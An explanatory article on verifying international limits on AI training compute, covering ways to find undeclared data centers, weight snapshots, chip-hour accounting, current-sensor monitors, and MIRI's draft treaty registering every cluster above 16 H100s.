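Whether a search is good enough depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit on training compute. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above a certain size. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about eight years to reach. Inspectors enforcing that limit could focus mostly on much larger sites, which are easier to see. Another proposal sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in about 290 days. Satellites would hardly help find a cluster of that size.

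Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis using open sources. It shows that data centers of that size can be detected, but smaller ones may be detectable too. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and it is very uncertain how much an owner could gain by active concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and political obstacles, such as whether a government would let foreign inspectors follow up a suspicion. These might prevent a search from succeeding before the technical limits do.

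### Why inspectors need leads

Suppose inspectors know that one of 30,000 buildings contains a hidden cluster. If they visit 300 at random, they have a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 50% chance, they would have to visit 15,000.

The figure of 30,000 is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, including 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. These counts include only facilities that people already call data centers. If the hidden cluster could be in an old factory, the list would be much longer and the chance lower than 1%.

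Now suppose other evidence narrows the list to 500 buildings, with an 80% chance that the hidden cluster is in one of them. The same 300 visits would then have a 48% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore gain more from a moderately reliable lead than from a few hundred extra visits.

#### Electricity records

Most businesses use less electricity at night, but a data center's demand stays fairly flat. An electricity company can therefore look for customers with a large, steady load, though aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have one. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A data center that draws only 0.1 MW is hidden among millions of ordinary customers.

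Electricity records are most useful when combined with images, because together they can reveal a suspicious mismatch, such as a building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 MW all night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the electricity company has to cooperate, which it may not do if its own government is hiding the site, and that an owner can generate power without using the grid. But private power plants also leave traces, such as the exhaust stacks of gas turbines, which analysts have spotted from above at a site in Memphis.

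#### Purchases and payments

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land. At that rate, a 10 MW site costs about $380 million. It is hard to spend that much without leaving invoices at many companies. Baker and colleagues suggest using the public statements and private records of companies that supply the specialized components a data center needs besides AI chips. An investigator might notice a buyer who orders cooling equipment for a large data center but has no declared data center to put it in.

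The post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a broader system, named after anti-money laundering rules. It would track key points in the AI infrastructure supply chain to detect anyone preparing or carrying out a large training run. The post suggests that SemiAnalysis's model of the data center industry may already do something similar. The Federation of American Scientists says SemiAnalysis sells that model to companies for business forecasting. A treaty authority would therefore have to buy access or build its own.

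Smaller sites leave less financial evidence, much as they give off less heat. A site with 1,000 H100s would cost about $38 million at Epoch AI's rate. One with 100 would cost about $4 million, an amount many businesses spend on equipment without attracting attention. Financial evidence is also less useful for finding government sites than company sites, because a government can pay from a secret military budget and buy from suppliers it controls.

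#### Staff and whistleblowers

Builders, electricians, guards and researchers all have to know something about a secret data center, and any of them could report it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20.

The 1% figure is invented, and the true rate would vary widely between countries. It could be far lower where whistleblowers risk prison. People who work together may also share the same loyalty or fear, so their decisions aren't independent. Many workers wouldn't know they had anything to report. An electrician can see that a building is full of computers but can't tell whether the owner has registered them. A public registry with addresses would help, because anyone who worked at a site could look it up. But governments might refuse to publish the addresses of military data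 centers, leaving the staff there with no way to check.

Under some of the proposals, an agency would also monitor where AI researchers work. If several specialists in large-scale training left their jobs and stopped publishing, the agency might want to know who had hired them. This would be weak evidence by itself, since companies often keep research secret for commercial reasons.

#### Intelligence agencies

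Governments can combine all these leads with spies and intercepted messages, which private groups like Epoch AI can't. Intercepting a data center's network traffic may be of limited use, because the enormous amount of data that chips exchange during a training run stays inside the cluster, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect traffic to the outside world to be modest and irregular. Intercepted conversations among the people who order the equipment could reveal more.

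Agencies also have instruments that detect underground construction and sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery. Vibration sensors generally have to be close to the building, so an agency would use them to check a site it already suspects. As in nuclear safeguards, the agency then has to decide whether to share what it knows.

Inspectors still have to confirm any lead on site. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open sources to be most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites, because a picture of rooftop coolers doesn't show what is inside the building. They also recommend checking declared data centers for hidden rooms. None of the leads described here would point very clearly to an undeclared cluster in a declared data center, because the declared operations would explain its coolers, its power supply and most of its deliveries.

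### Data centers under water

An owner could also try to hide a data center from satellites by putting it on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a large model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice.

Small underwater data centers exist. Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial ones. But Microsoft's capsule drew only 0.24 MW, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, at least 600 times as much. The study assumes such a cluster would be split among 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, and nobody has demonstrated a fully submerged capsule of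 that power.

Repairs would be a much bigger obstacle to an undersea data center than electricity or cooling, since submarine cables already carry more power than it would need and seawater is an excellent coolant. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Common repairs, such as unplugging and cleaning an optical connection, have to be done by hand, and operators of today's sealed capsules have to raise the whole capsule to fix anything. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-funded state could do this, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost and speed.

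Such a cluster would be difficult to find once it was running. In most coastal waters, the heat would spread out too much for any surface warming to stand out from natural variation. A listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick up the hum of the electrical equipment, which usually means entering the country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would need other evidence to identify the source. A small underwater vehicle could image the capsules with sonar, if a treaty allowed one to operate there.

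Construction would be far easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help spot one that has stopped. Satellites can also watch the shipyards able to make large pressure-resistant hulls, where the capsules would have to be built. A state that laid its cable before the treaty, or as part of a believable commercial project, could escape notice at this stage, but repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the same spot.

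Teague and colleagues think a large cluster would be much harder to hide on the seabed than underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Repairs are simpler on land, and deliveries and staff at an industrial building attract little attention. Land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but Teague and colleagues expect this to matter less than the difficulty of hiding marine construction. An authority with a limited budget could therefore monitor the few cable ships and shipyards and spend most of its effort searching on land.

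## Checking that registered data centers hide no training run

Finding a data center doesn't show what its chips compute. From outside, a data center running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model, and even an inspector beside the servers learns almost nothing about their calculations without special tools. An owner could therefore register the building, declare most of its work and run an undeclared training job on the same machines. To rule this out, inspectors have to establish that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

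### Snapshots of the weights

An early design for this check came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model of the time. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the weights in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash, a short number that serves as the copy's fingerprint.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, with its data, its settings and a series of checkpoints, which are complete sets of weights saved along the way.
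3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the registry, confirm their serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce the training record that led to those weights. The verifier re-runs parts of the record to see whether it really does.

A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. But each piece has millions of numbers, and the run's data and settings determine them almost entirely, so an owner would find it very hard to invent a different, innocent run that produces the same piece.

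Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a single chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and a rule forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP. To be cautious, Shavit assumes that the chips work at full speed, so about 314 of them could do that much computation in a year. A chip picked at random has a 0.31% chance of being one of them. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of having saved one in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, and

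chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.003)^inspections

With 771 inspections a year, the company would have a 90% chance of being caught, even though inspectors would have looked at less than 1% of its chips. At the more realistic utilization of 40%, the run would need about 785 chips, and about 300 inspections would be enough for the same chance of catching it.

A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the owner exceeded the limit, since the owner might have stopped before reaching it. The 90% figure therefore applies to runs of twice the limit. An authority that wants the same odds for runs at the limit can do the calculation with half the limit. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the owner, because the inspectors keep coming back, and Shavit puts the gain at less than 5%.

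The table gives the inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of detection.

| Size of run | Owner has 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

The smaller a run is relative to everything the owner's chips could do, the more inspections it takes to rule out. The work therefore also grows with the world's stock of chips. Shavit calculated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, assuming a stock equal to 30 million H100s. The IAEA had 280 inspectors at the time. For the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's growth rate implies for the end of 2026, the same calculation gives nearly 390 inspectors, rising to about 1,000 after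 another year of such growth.

The scheme couldn't cover every chip, and more inspectors wouldn't change that. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from saving snapshots. The system could then show only that no forbidden run took place on chips the owner had agreed to have monitored, and an owner who wanted to hide a run would use the others. Many chips already sold also lack the security features the scheme needs.

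Shavit also left open how to tell a genuine training record from a forgery. An owner might use a lot of computation to construct a false record that ends in the right weights, and the methods available in 2023 for detecting forgeries relied on rules of thumb that other researchers had already defeated. One proposed defense is to make the owner submit a fingerprint of the data and settings before training begins. The owner doesn't yet know what weights a chip will save, so they can't fit a false record to them. This works less well when a model generates its own data during training.

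### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting starts from the total compute a data center has available. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and its declared work has to account for nearly all of them.

An owner can hide a training run even when the declared hours add up. Suppose the owner declares a single training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP that took all 10,000 chips the whole month. The hours match, but at 40% utilization the chips could have finished in about 15 days. Either the run was inefficient or the chips spent half the month on something else. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the work should need, and detailed measurements that don't fit the kind of work declared.

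None of these signs is conclusive, because honest work varies so much. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programmers' skill. To judge whether 30 days was reasonable for a job, an inspector has to find out how fast that job can run.

The most direct way to check a data center's reported work is to rerun some of it on chips the inspector trusts. For a training run, the inspector takes two neighboring checkpoints, repeats the steps between them and sees whether the result nearly matches the second checkpoint. For a model that serves customers, the inspector reruns a random sample of the logged requests and compares the new answers with the logged ones. Many scientific simulations also save their state at intervals, so an inspector can check them in much the same way as training runs.

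Sampling works well against a record with many false segments. If 50 of 1,000 segments are false, re-running 60 at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 6%. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need so little computation that inspectors can apply them to every segment. For example, a model usually performs better on data it has just seen, so a checkpoint that does no better on the data supposedly used just before it is suspicious. Researchers have tested such methods in a few experiments, but nobody has shown that the methods would stop a forger with a government's resources.

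Even an honest training run may not repeat exactly, because small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic build up over many steps. The inspector therefore has to allow some difference between the original run and the repeat, which a forger could exploit. Baker and colleagues think engineers could remove this randomness with little overhead when a finished model is answering requests, but training is harder to repeat exactly.

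Owners could also declare work that never happened, or overstate how much computation a job needed. Re-running a declared program may confirm its result without showing that all its calculations were necessary. Inspectors can limit this by capping the number of near-duplicate jobs they accept and by examining the code for operations that don't affect the result. Baker and colleagues expect examining the code to be the most difficult of the checks on inflated claims.

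### Measuring the current

Reports from the chip on what it computed would give inspectors the clearest view, but the owner has the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose separate devices that both sides have examined. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between servers or chips. An analog sensor measures physical signals such as electric current, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Both could go into existing data centers without replacing the AI chips.

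*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the best recent test of an electric-current sensor. Kimpson put a measuring coil around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, served requests, did other work or sat idle.

Earlier detection programs mostly learned to recognize training from examples of it. Kimpson reports that such programs reached 97 to 98% accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43% when someone disguised the training in a way the examples didn't cover. Kimpson's program learned only from recordings of permitted work, which were of serving requests and sitting idle. It flagged any five-second window that looked different from those recordings, so it didn't need examples of disguised training.

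It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

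The detection results are impressive, but the false alarm rate is much less certain. The chip was busy for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. No alarm occurred in those 28 minutes, but Kimpson estimates that such a short test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 10,000 individually monitored chips would send inspectors more than 1,100 alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before deciding what to investigate, and Kimpson's experiment had only one chip.

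The method also depends on the reference, the recordings of permitted work that the program learns from. Kimpson made these honestly, but in practice they would come from the owner's chips, with the owner's software running. The monitor can fail in two very different ways if the reference is wrong:

- **Loudly:** When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Nobody could overlook this.
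- **Silently:** If the owner trains a model while the inspectors make the reference, the monitor can come to accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, just like a monitor that works.

An honest mistake in assembling the reference can also make the monitor fail silently. The reference has two parts. The first teaches the monitor what permitted work looks like, and the second sets how different a window must be to count as suspicious. When Kimpson put idle time only in the second part, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

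Inspectors therefore have to control how the reference is made and ensure that no training runs during the recording. They should also record on several days, because in a small side test, monitors with a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days. Afterwards, they can run some training of their own and check whether the monitor flags it. The monitor that failed because of the misplaced idle time flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so this test exposed it. The test doesn't expose every fault, because a monitor may still recognize undisguised training after it has stopped recognizing disguised training.

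An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, not necessarily training. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This suits a check for completeness, since the owner was supposed to declare everything, but someone still has to find out what the chip did. Because the monitor reacts to any undeclared work, inspectors also need a recording of every kind of work the owner declares. Kimpson's declaration covered one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models, while a real data center may serve dozens of models to a changing set of customers. Kimpson also did not test an owner who studies the monitor and adapts the disguise to it.

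Other work examines how much computation took place instead of what kind. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power reading allows. According to Kimpson, this limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers used the power draw of a whole data center to detect training hidden among declared work, but only in simulated readings, because they had no real ones.

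### A company's log of its own work

A company's own engineers already know much about what its chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also list the code and data used, and entries for jobs that run a finished model would name the model. If an AI agent started a job, the entry would identify that agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of jobs back to its origin.

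The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in which companies move computing from research to serving customers. Each company would sort its work into research that makes AI more capable and everything else, estimate how much of its hardware was idle, and publish each share of its computing, perhaps every two weeks. In one hypothetical disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research and state the likely error in its figures. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

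A secret training run would have to be missing from this database or appear in it as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this is an estimate for a system that nobody has tried yet.

Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the rule. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts research on capabilities from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and a 6% error wouldn't hide the difference. A ban on single large runs requires much more accuracy. If the error is a share of all computing, it equals 12,000 H100-equivalents at a company with 200,000. At 40% utilization, these could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is more than California's threshold. As the company buys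 more chips, the same percentage could hide a larger run.

An advantage of the database over sensors is that it puts named people on record. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry legal liability, such as financial reports. They expect that a chief executive who has to sign such a figure would want to be very sure of it and would have staff check it. Legal liability wouldn't stop an executive willing to lie, and it would be of little use against a government that runs its own data centers.

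### What inspectors may learn

Re-running a company's work requires its code, data and weights, which are among the most valuable things it owns. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Baker and colleagues cite, describe a similar problem in arms control. An inspection thorough enough to show that a country is complying may also reveal enough to make that country less secure, so governments sometimes prefer having no agreement to having one they can verify.

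The conflict is sharper for AI than for most weapons. Unlike a missile, a model can be stolen during an inspection, because anyone who copies its weights has the model. Governments also use their chips for military work that they would never show a rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, that whether an agreement can be verified may determine whether it is politically possible.

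Companies and auditors have the same dispute within a single country. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes auditors who want more access to models and companies that refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy, and reports no resolution so far. One option is to give a few evaluators wide access inside a company. Another is to rely on many outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

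Most verification proposals try to avoid this choice by filtering what inspectors learn. The inspector's software has access to everything but reports only its conclusion. Shavit and Baker et al. both propose running this software in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that the two sides help to secure. In Baker et al.'s version, the inspectors supply and guard the chips, so they can rely on the results. The cluster has no connection to the outside world, and the owner controls what leaves the room and has staff watch the inspectors work, so the secrets stay inside.

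In outline, the owner would first hand over only the fingerprints of its training records. The inspectors would later pick some of the records, and the owner would load those in full into the trusted cluster. The cluster would confirm that they match the fingerprints, so the owner can't have rewritten them after learning which ones the inspectors chose. It would then re-run the chosen segments of training and report whether they passed.

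A "pass" or "fail" answer gives an inspector one bit of information. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, so extracting it at a thousand answers a day would take nearly 18 million years. An inspector therefore couldn't realistically steal the weights through the answers, but a few well-chosen questions could still reveal a smaller secret, such as an unusual training method.

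The owner would like to see every test in advance, but the inspectors would rather keep some secret, since an owner who knows the tests can prepare a record that passes. Shavit notes that the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods either. Baker and colleagues suggest that the software could enforce agreed limits on secret tests, for example by letting the tests run a model but not read its individual weights.

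Filtering also limits what inspectors can discover. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors found the mismatch between plutonium and waste because they could take samples away and study them freely. If a program returns only "pass" or "fail", inspectors can't notice anything odd that it doesn't test for. If it reports a failure, they may need to see more to find out whether the cause was cheating or a software fault, and the owner may refuse just when the answer matters most. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what inspectors are allowed to see after an unexplained failure.

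### What is ready and what isn't

Some chips can already do part of the filtering themselves through confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware and lets the chip certify which program it ran. Nvidia and Huawei, among others, have built or announced versions of it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

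These features protect customers' data from ordinary attackers. A treaty would require them to withstand the government that owns the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could. They cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in the versions made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware of a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data center chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

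The table summarizes the state of each method, mostly from the assessment by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the chip | Confidential computing, secure startup | Designs that withstand a hostile owner, and logs the owner can't leave out |
| Network taps | Outline designs | Devices both sides trust, and software to match the traffic to the declared work |
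| Current and power sensors | Kimpson's test on one chip | Tests on clusters, sealed server cases, and good estimates of the power each job needs |
| Re-running declared work | Small experiments | Trusted clusters, and reliable tests for forged records |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Long use in other fields | Evidence of how often they would expose a hidden run |

Researchers have begun to work on the missing parts. At a May meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. But Baker and colleagues expect that until there is substantial progress on the problems they list, a determined owner could get around both the chip's own reports and the outside devices.

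Until then, an authority would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblower programs, which it could set up quickly and with little new technology. These may work less well against a hidden run in a registered data center than against a secret building, because the run needs no new construction, deliveries or guards. Technicians would see the same machines doing what looks like their usual work, and only the few people who started the run might know about it.

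## A draft treaty to register every cluster above 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these checks in a single draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and MIRI expects that it would most likely kill everyone if built with today's methods. The treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It would rely on a registry of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, the most demanding AI registry proposed so far.

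The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its Executive Council. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the registry and coordinate inspections. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
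| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below those in current law. The EU's notification duty starts at ten times the training compute that the treaty would ban, and California's rules start at a hundred times. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A run at that limit costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so the ban would affect many small companies that current laws don't cover. For hardware, the gap is larger still, since President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at roughly 100,000 H100s, some 6,000 times the size at which this registry begins.

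### Declaring the chips and moving them

Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction. This rule would prevent a problem that arose in Iraq, where the missile count remained unresolved partly because the government had destroyed some missiles without inspectors present.

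Many owners would also have to stop housing their own chips. A large data center could stay where it is, with inspectors and cameras added, but clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to a limited number of guarded sites. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues see destroying the chips as the only alternative for now, because current chips aren't secure enough to monitor remotely. They expect better security to take another two to five years to develop. Bringing the chips together also makes it easier to disable them if a state breaks the agreement.

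Sets of 16 or fewer H100s could stay outside the registry, which makes it harder to detect hidden chips by comparing the number made with the numbers destroyed and registered. If 10,000 owners each kept 16 H100s, 160,000 chips would be legally unregistered, and this comparison alone couldn't distinguish them from a hidden cluster of the same size. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be left over once authorities have cataloged the larger clusters, but they give no estimate. They ask states only to make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for signs that somebody is collecting chips.

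### Finding the clusters that nobody declared

An appendix to the draft gives a timetable for finding the remaining clusters. The last column shows how long the smallest cluster in each row would take to complete a training run of the banned size. These times are based on 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used in the earlier tables.

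| Clusters above | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 2 years |

Authorities who kept to this timetable would reach the smallest cluster in each row at about the time it could finish a banned run, or slightly earlier. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish one in less than three hours, so governments would have to know where the largest clusters were before the treaty began.

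The timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate every covered cluster, including the smallest. A government could submit its register on day 120 while its police still had about 20 months to look for clusters that should have been on it. Most chips would appear in the registry early because a few large sites hold them, but most clusters are small and would take longer to register.

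Domestic authorities would start with sales records from the past few years and interviews with people who build data centers. They could also pay owners to hand over chips, including broken but repairable ones, and pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. Inspectors would visit aluminum smelters to make sure nobody had turned one into a data center. Most of these methods depend on the government wanting to find unregistered clusters. If it secretly runs one itself, other states would need their own evidence.

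### Challenge inspections

A state that suspects an undeclared site could ask for a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, foreign officials could watch the site and search any vehicle that left. The searches matter because a cluster just above the limit can be three servers with eight H100s each, which would fit in a van.

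The council can approve an inspection only by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, and the draft doesn't exclude an accused state from the decision, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule would make little sense for a council of two, though the treaty could let either member order an inspection alone.

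The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. In the earlier example, there was an 80% chance that one of 500 buildings held a hidden cluster. Inspecting 20 of them at random would find it about 3% of the time. The inspections could therefore confirm a strong suspicion but would be nearly useless for a broad search.

### Protection for informants

Because of these limits, detection depends heavily on people who know about a violation and report it. The draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers, along with relatives who may be at risk. It voids confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting and makes retaliation a treaty violation. Member states would offer informants and their families asylum and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear safeguards system has no explicit protection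 of this kind, so its informants depend on the laws of the country they are informing on.

The asylum offer has some precedent. A 1949 American law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists. The treaty text doesn't promise informants money. Scher and colleagues think such a promise could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

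Asylum is most useful to whistleblowers who can leave the country, and a technician at a military base may not have a passport. A government that is already hiding a cluster is also unlikely to keep a promise not to punish whoever exposes it.

### Violations and states outside the treaty

A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council could then order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

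If that failed, member states could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. A state would have to treat these as a last resort, keep them proportionate and publicly explain its reasons. It wouldn't need permission, because the council would review the action only afterward. The United States could therefore bomb a suspicious building in China without China's consent, even though it would need that consent to inspect the building.

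This makes a false alarm far more dangerous than under a reporting law, where the worst result is usually an unnecessary investigation. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear power whose data center had just been destroyed by mistake might not accept that the strike was justified.

States that stay out would submit no register, so there would be nothing to check for completeness. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though they could still rent monitored chips abroad. Protective Actions would apply to them too. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

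### Why the limit is 16

The limit on unregistered hardware follows from the limit on training. At 40% utilization and with 16-bit arithmetic,

10^24 / (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years

Under the timetable's more favorable assumptions, the run would take two years. Both figures are impractically long for most purposes, and MIRI notes that a 730-day run would be unprecedented and somebody might notice it.

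Training on the same 16 chips could break the other rules much sooner. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in 7 to 18 days, and could exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of an existing model after 73 to 183 days. Even if a registry listed every covered cluster, some violations would still be possible on hardware that nobody had to register.

A lower limit would reduce this gap but affect more people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would break the rule by accident. Scher and colleagues would consider lowering the limit to eight, but MIRI concedes that even a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable."

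### What counts as one cluster

The registry covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines can carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together."

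The bandwidth test's threshold of 25 gigabits per second is below the speed of the networks that normally link AI hardware inside a data center and above the speed of almost any home or office internet connection. If a company has ten H100s in each of two offices in different cities and links them with a 40-gigabit line, they form one cluster of 20, which the company must register. With ordinary connections, they count as two separate sets of ten unless the company uses them for the same job.

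An inspector can measure the capacity of a cable, but to apply the third condition, the inspector has to know what the chips were doing. The owner of a small site could deny that it was working with any other site. Developers can increasingly spread training over separate sites, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains, and this has made the problem more serious.

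*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest decentralized training run published by March 2026, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model. *ImportAI 449* reports that about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the amount at which the treaty would ban training. However, eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to register under the original definition.

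*Agora*, published in July 2026, describes a much smaller run on mostly consumer processors. The run used 330 contributors' machines over 40 days to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. That is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require monitoring under the treaty but only a fortieth of the banned size. Both projects were public, and a secret network of this kind couldn't recruit volunteers online.

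### The memory limit

The treaty already prohibited unregistered networks of small sites, but MIRI concluded that the prohibition would be hard to enforce. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* therefore added a second limit, under which a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

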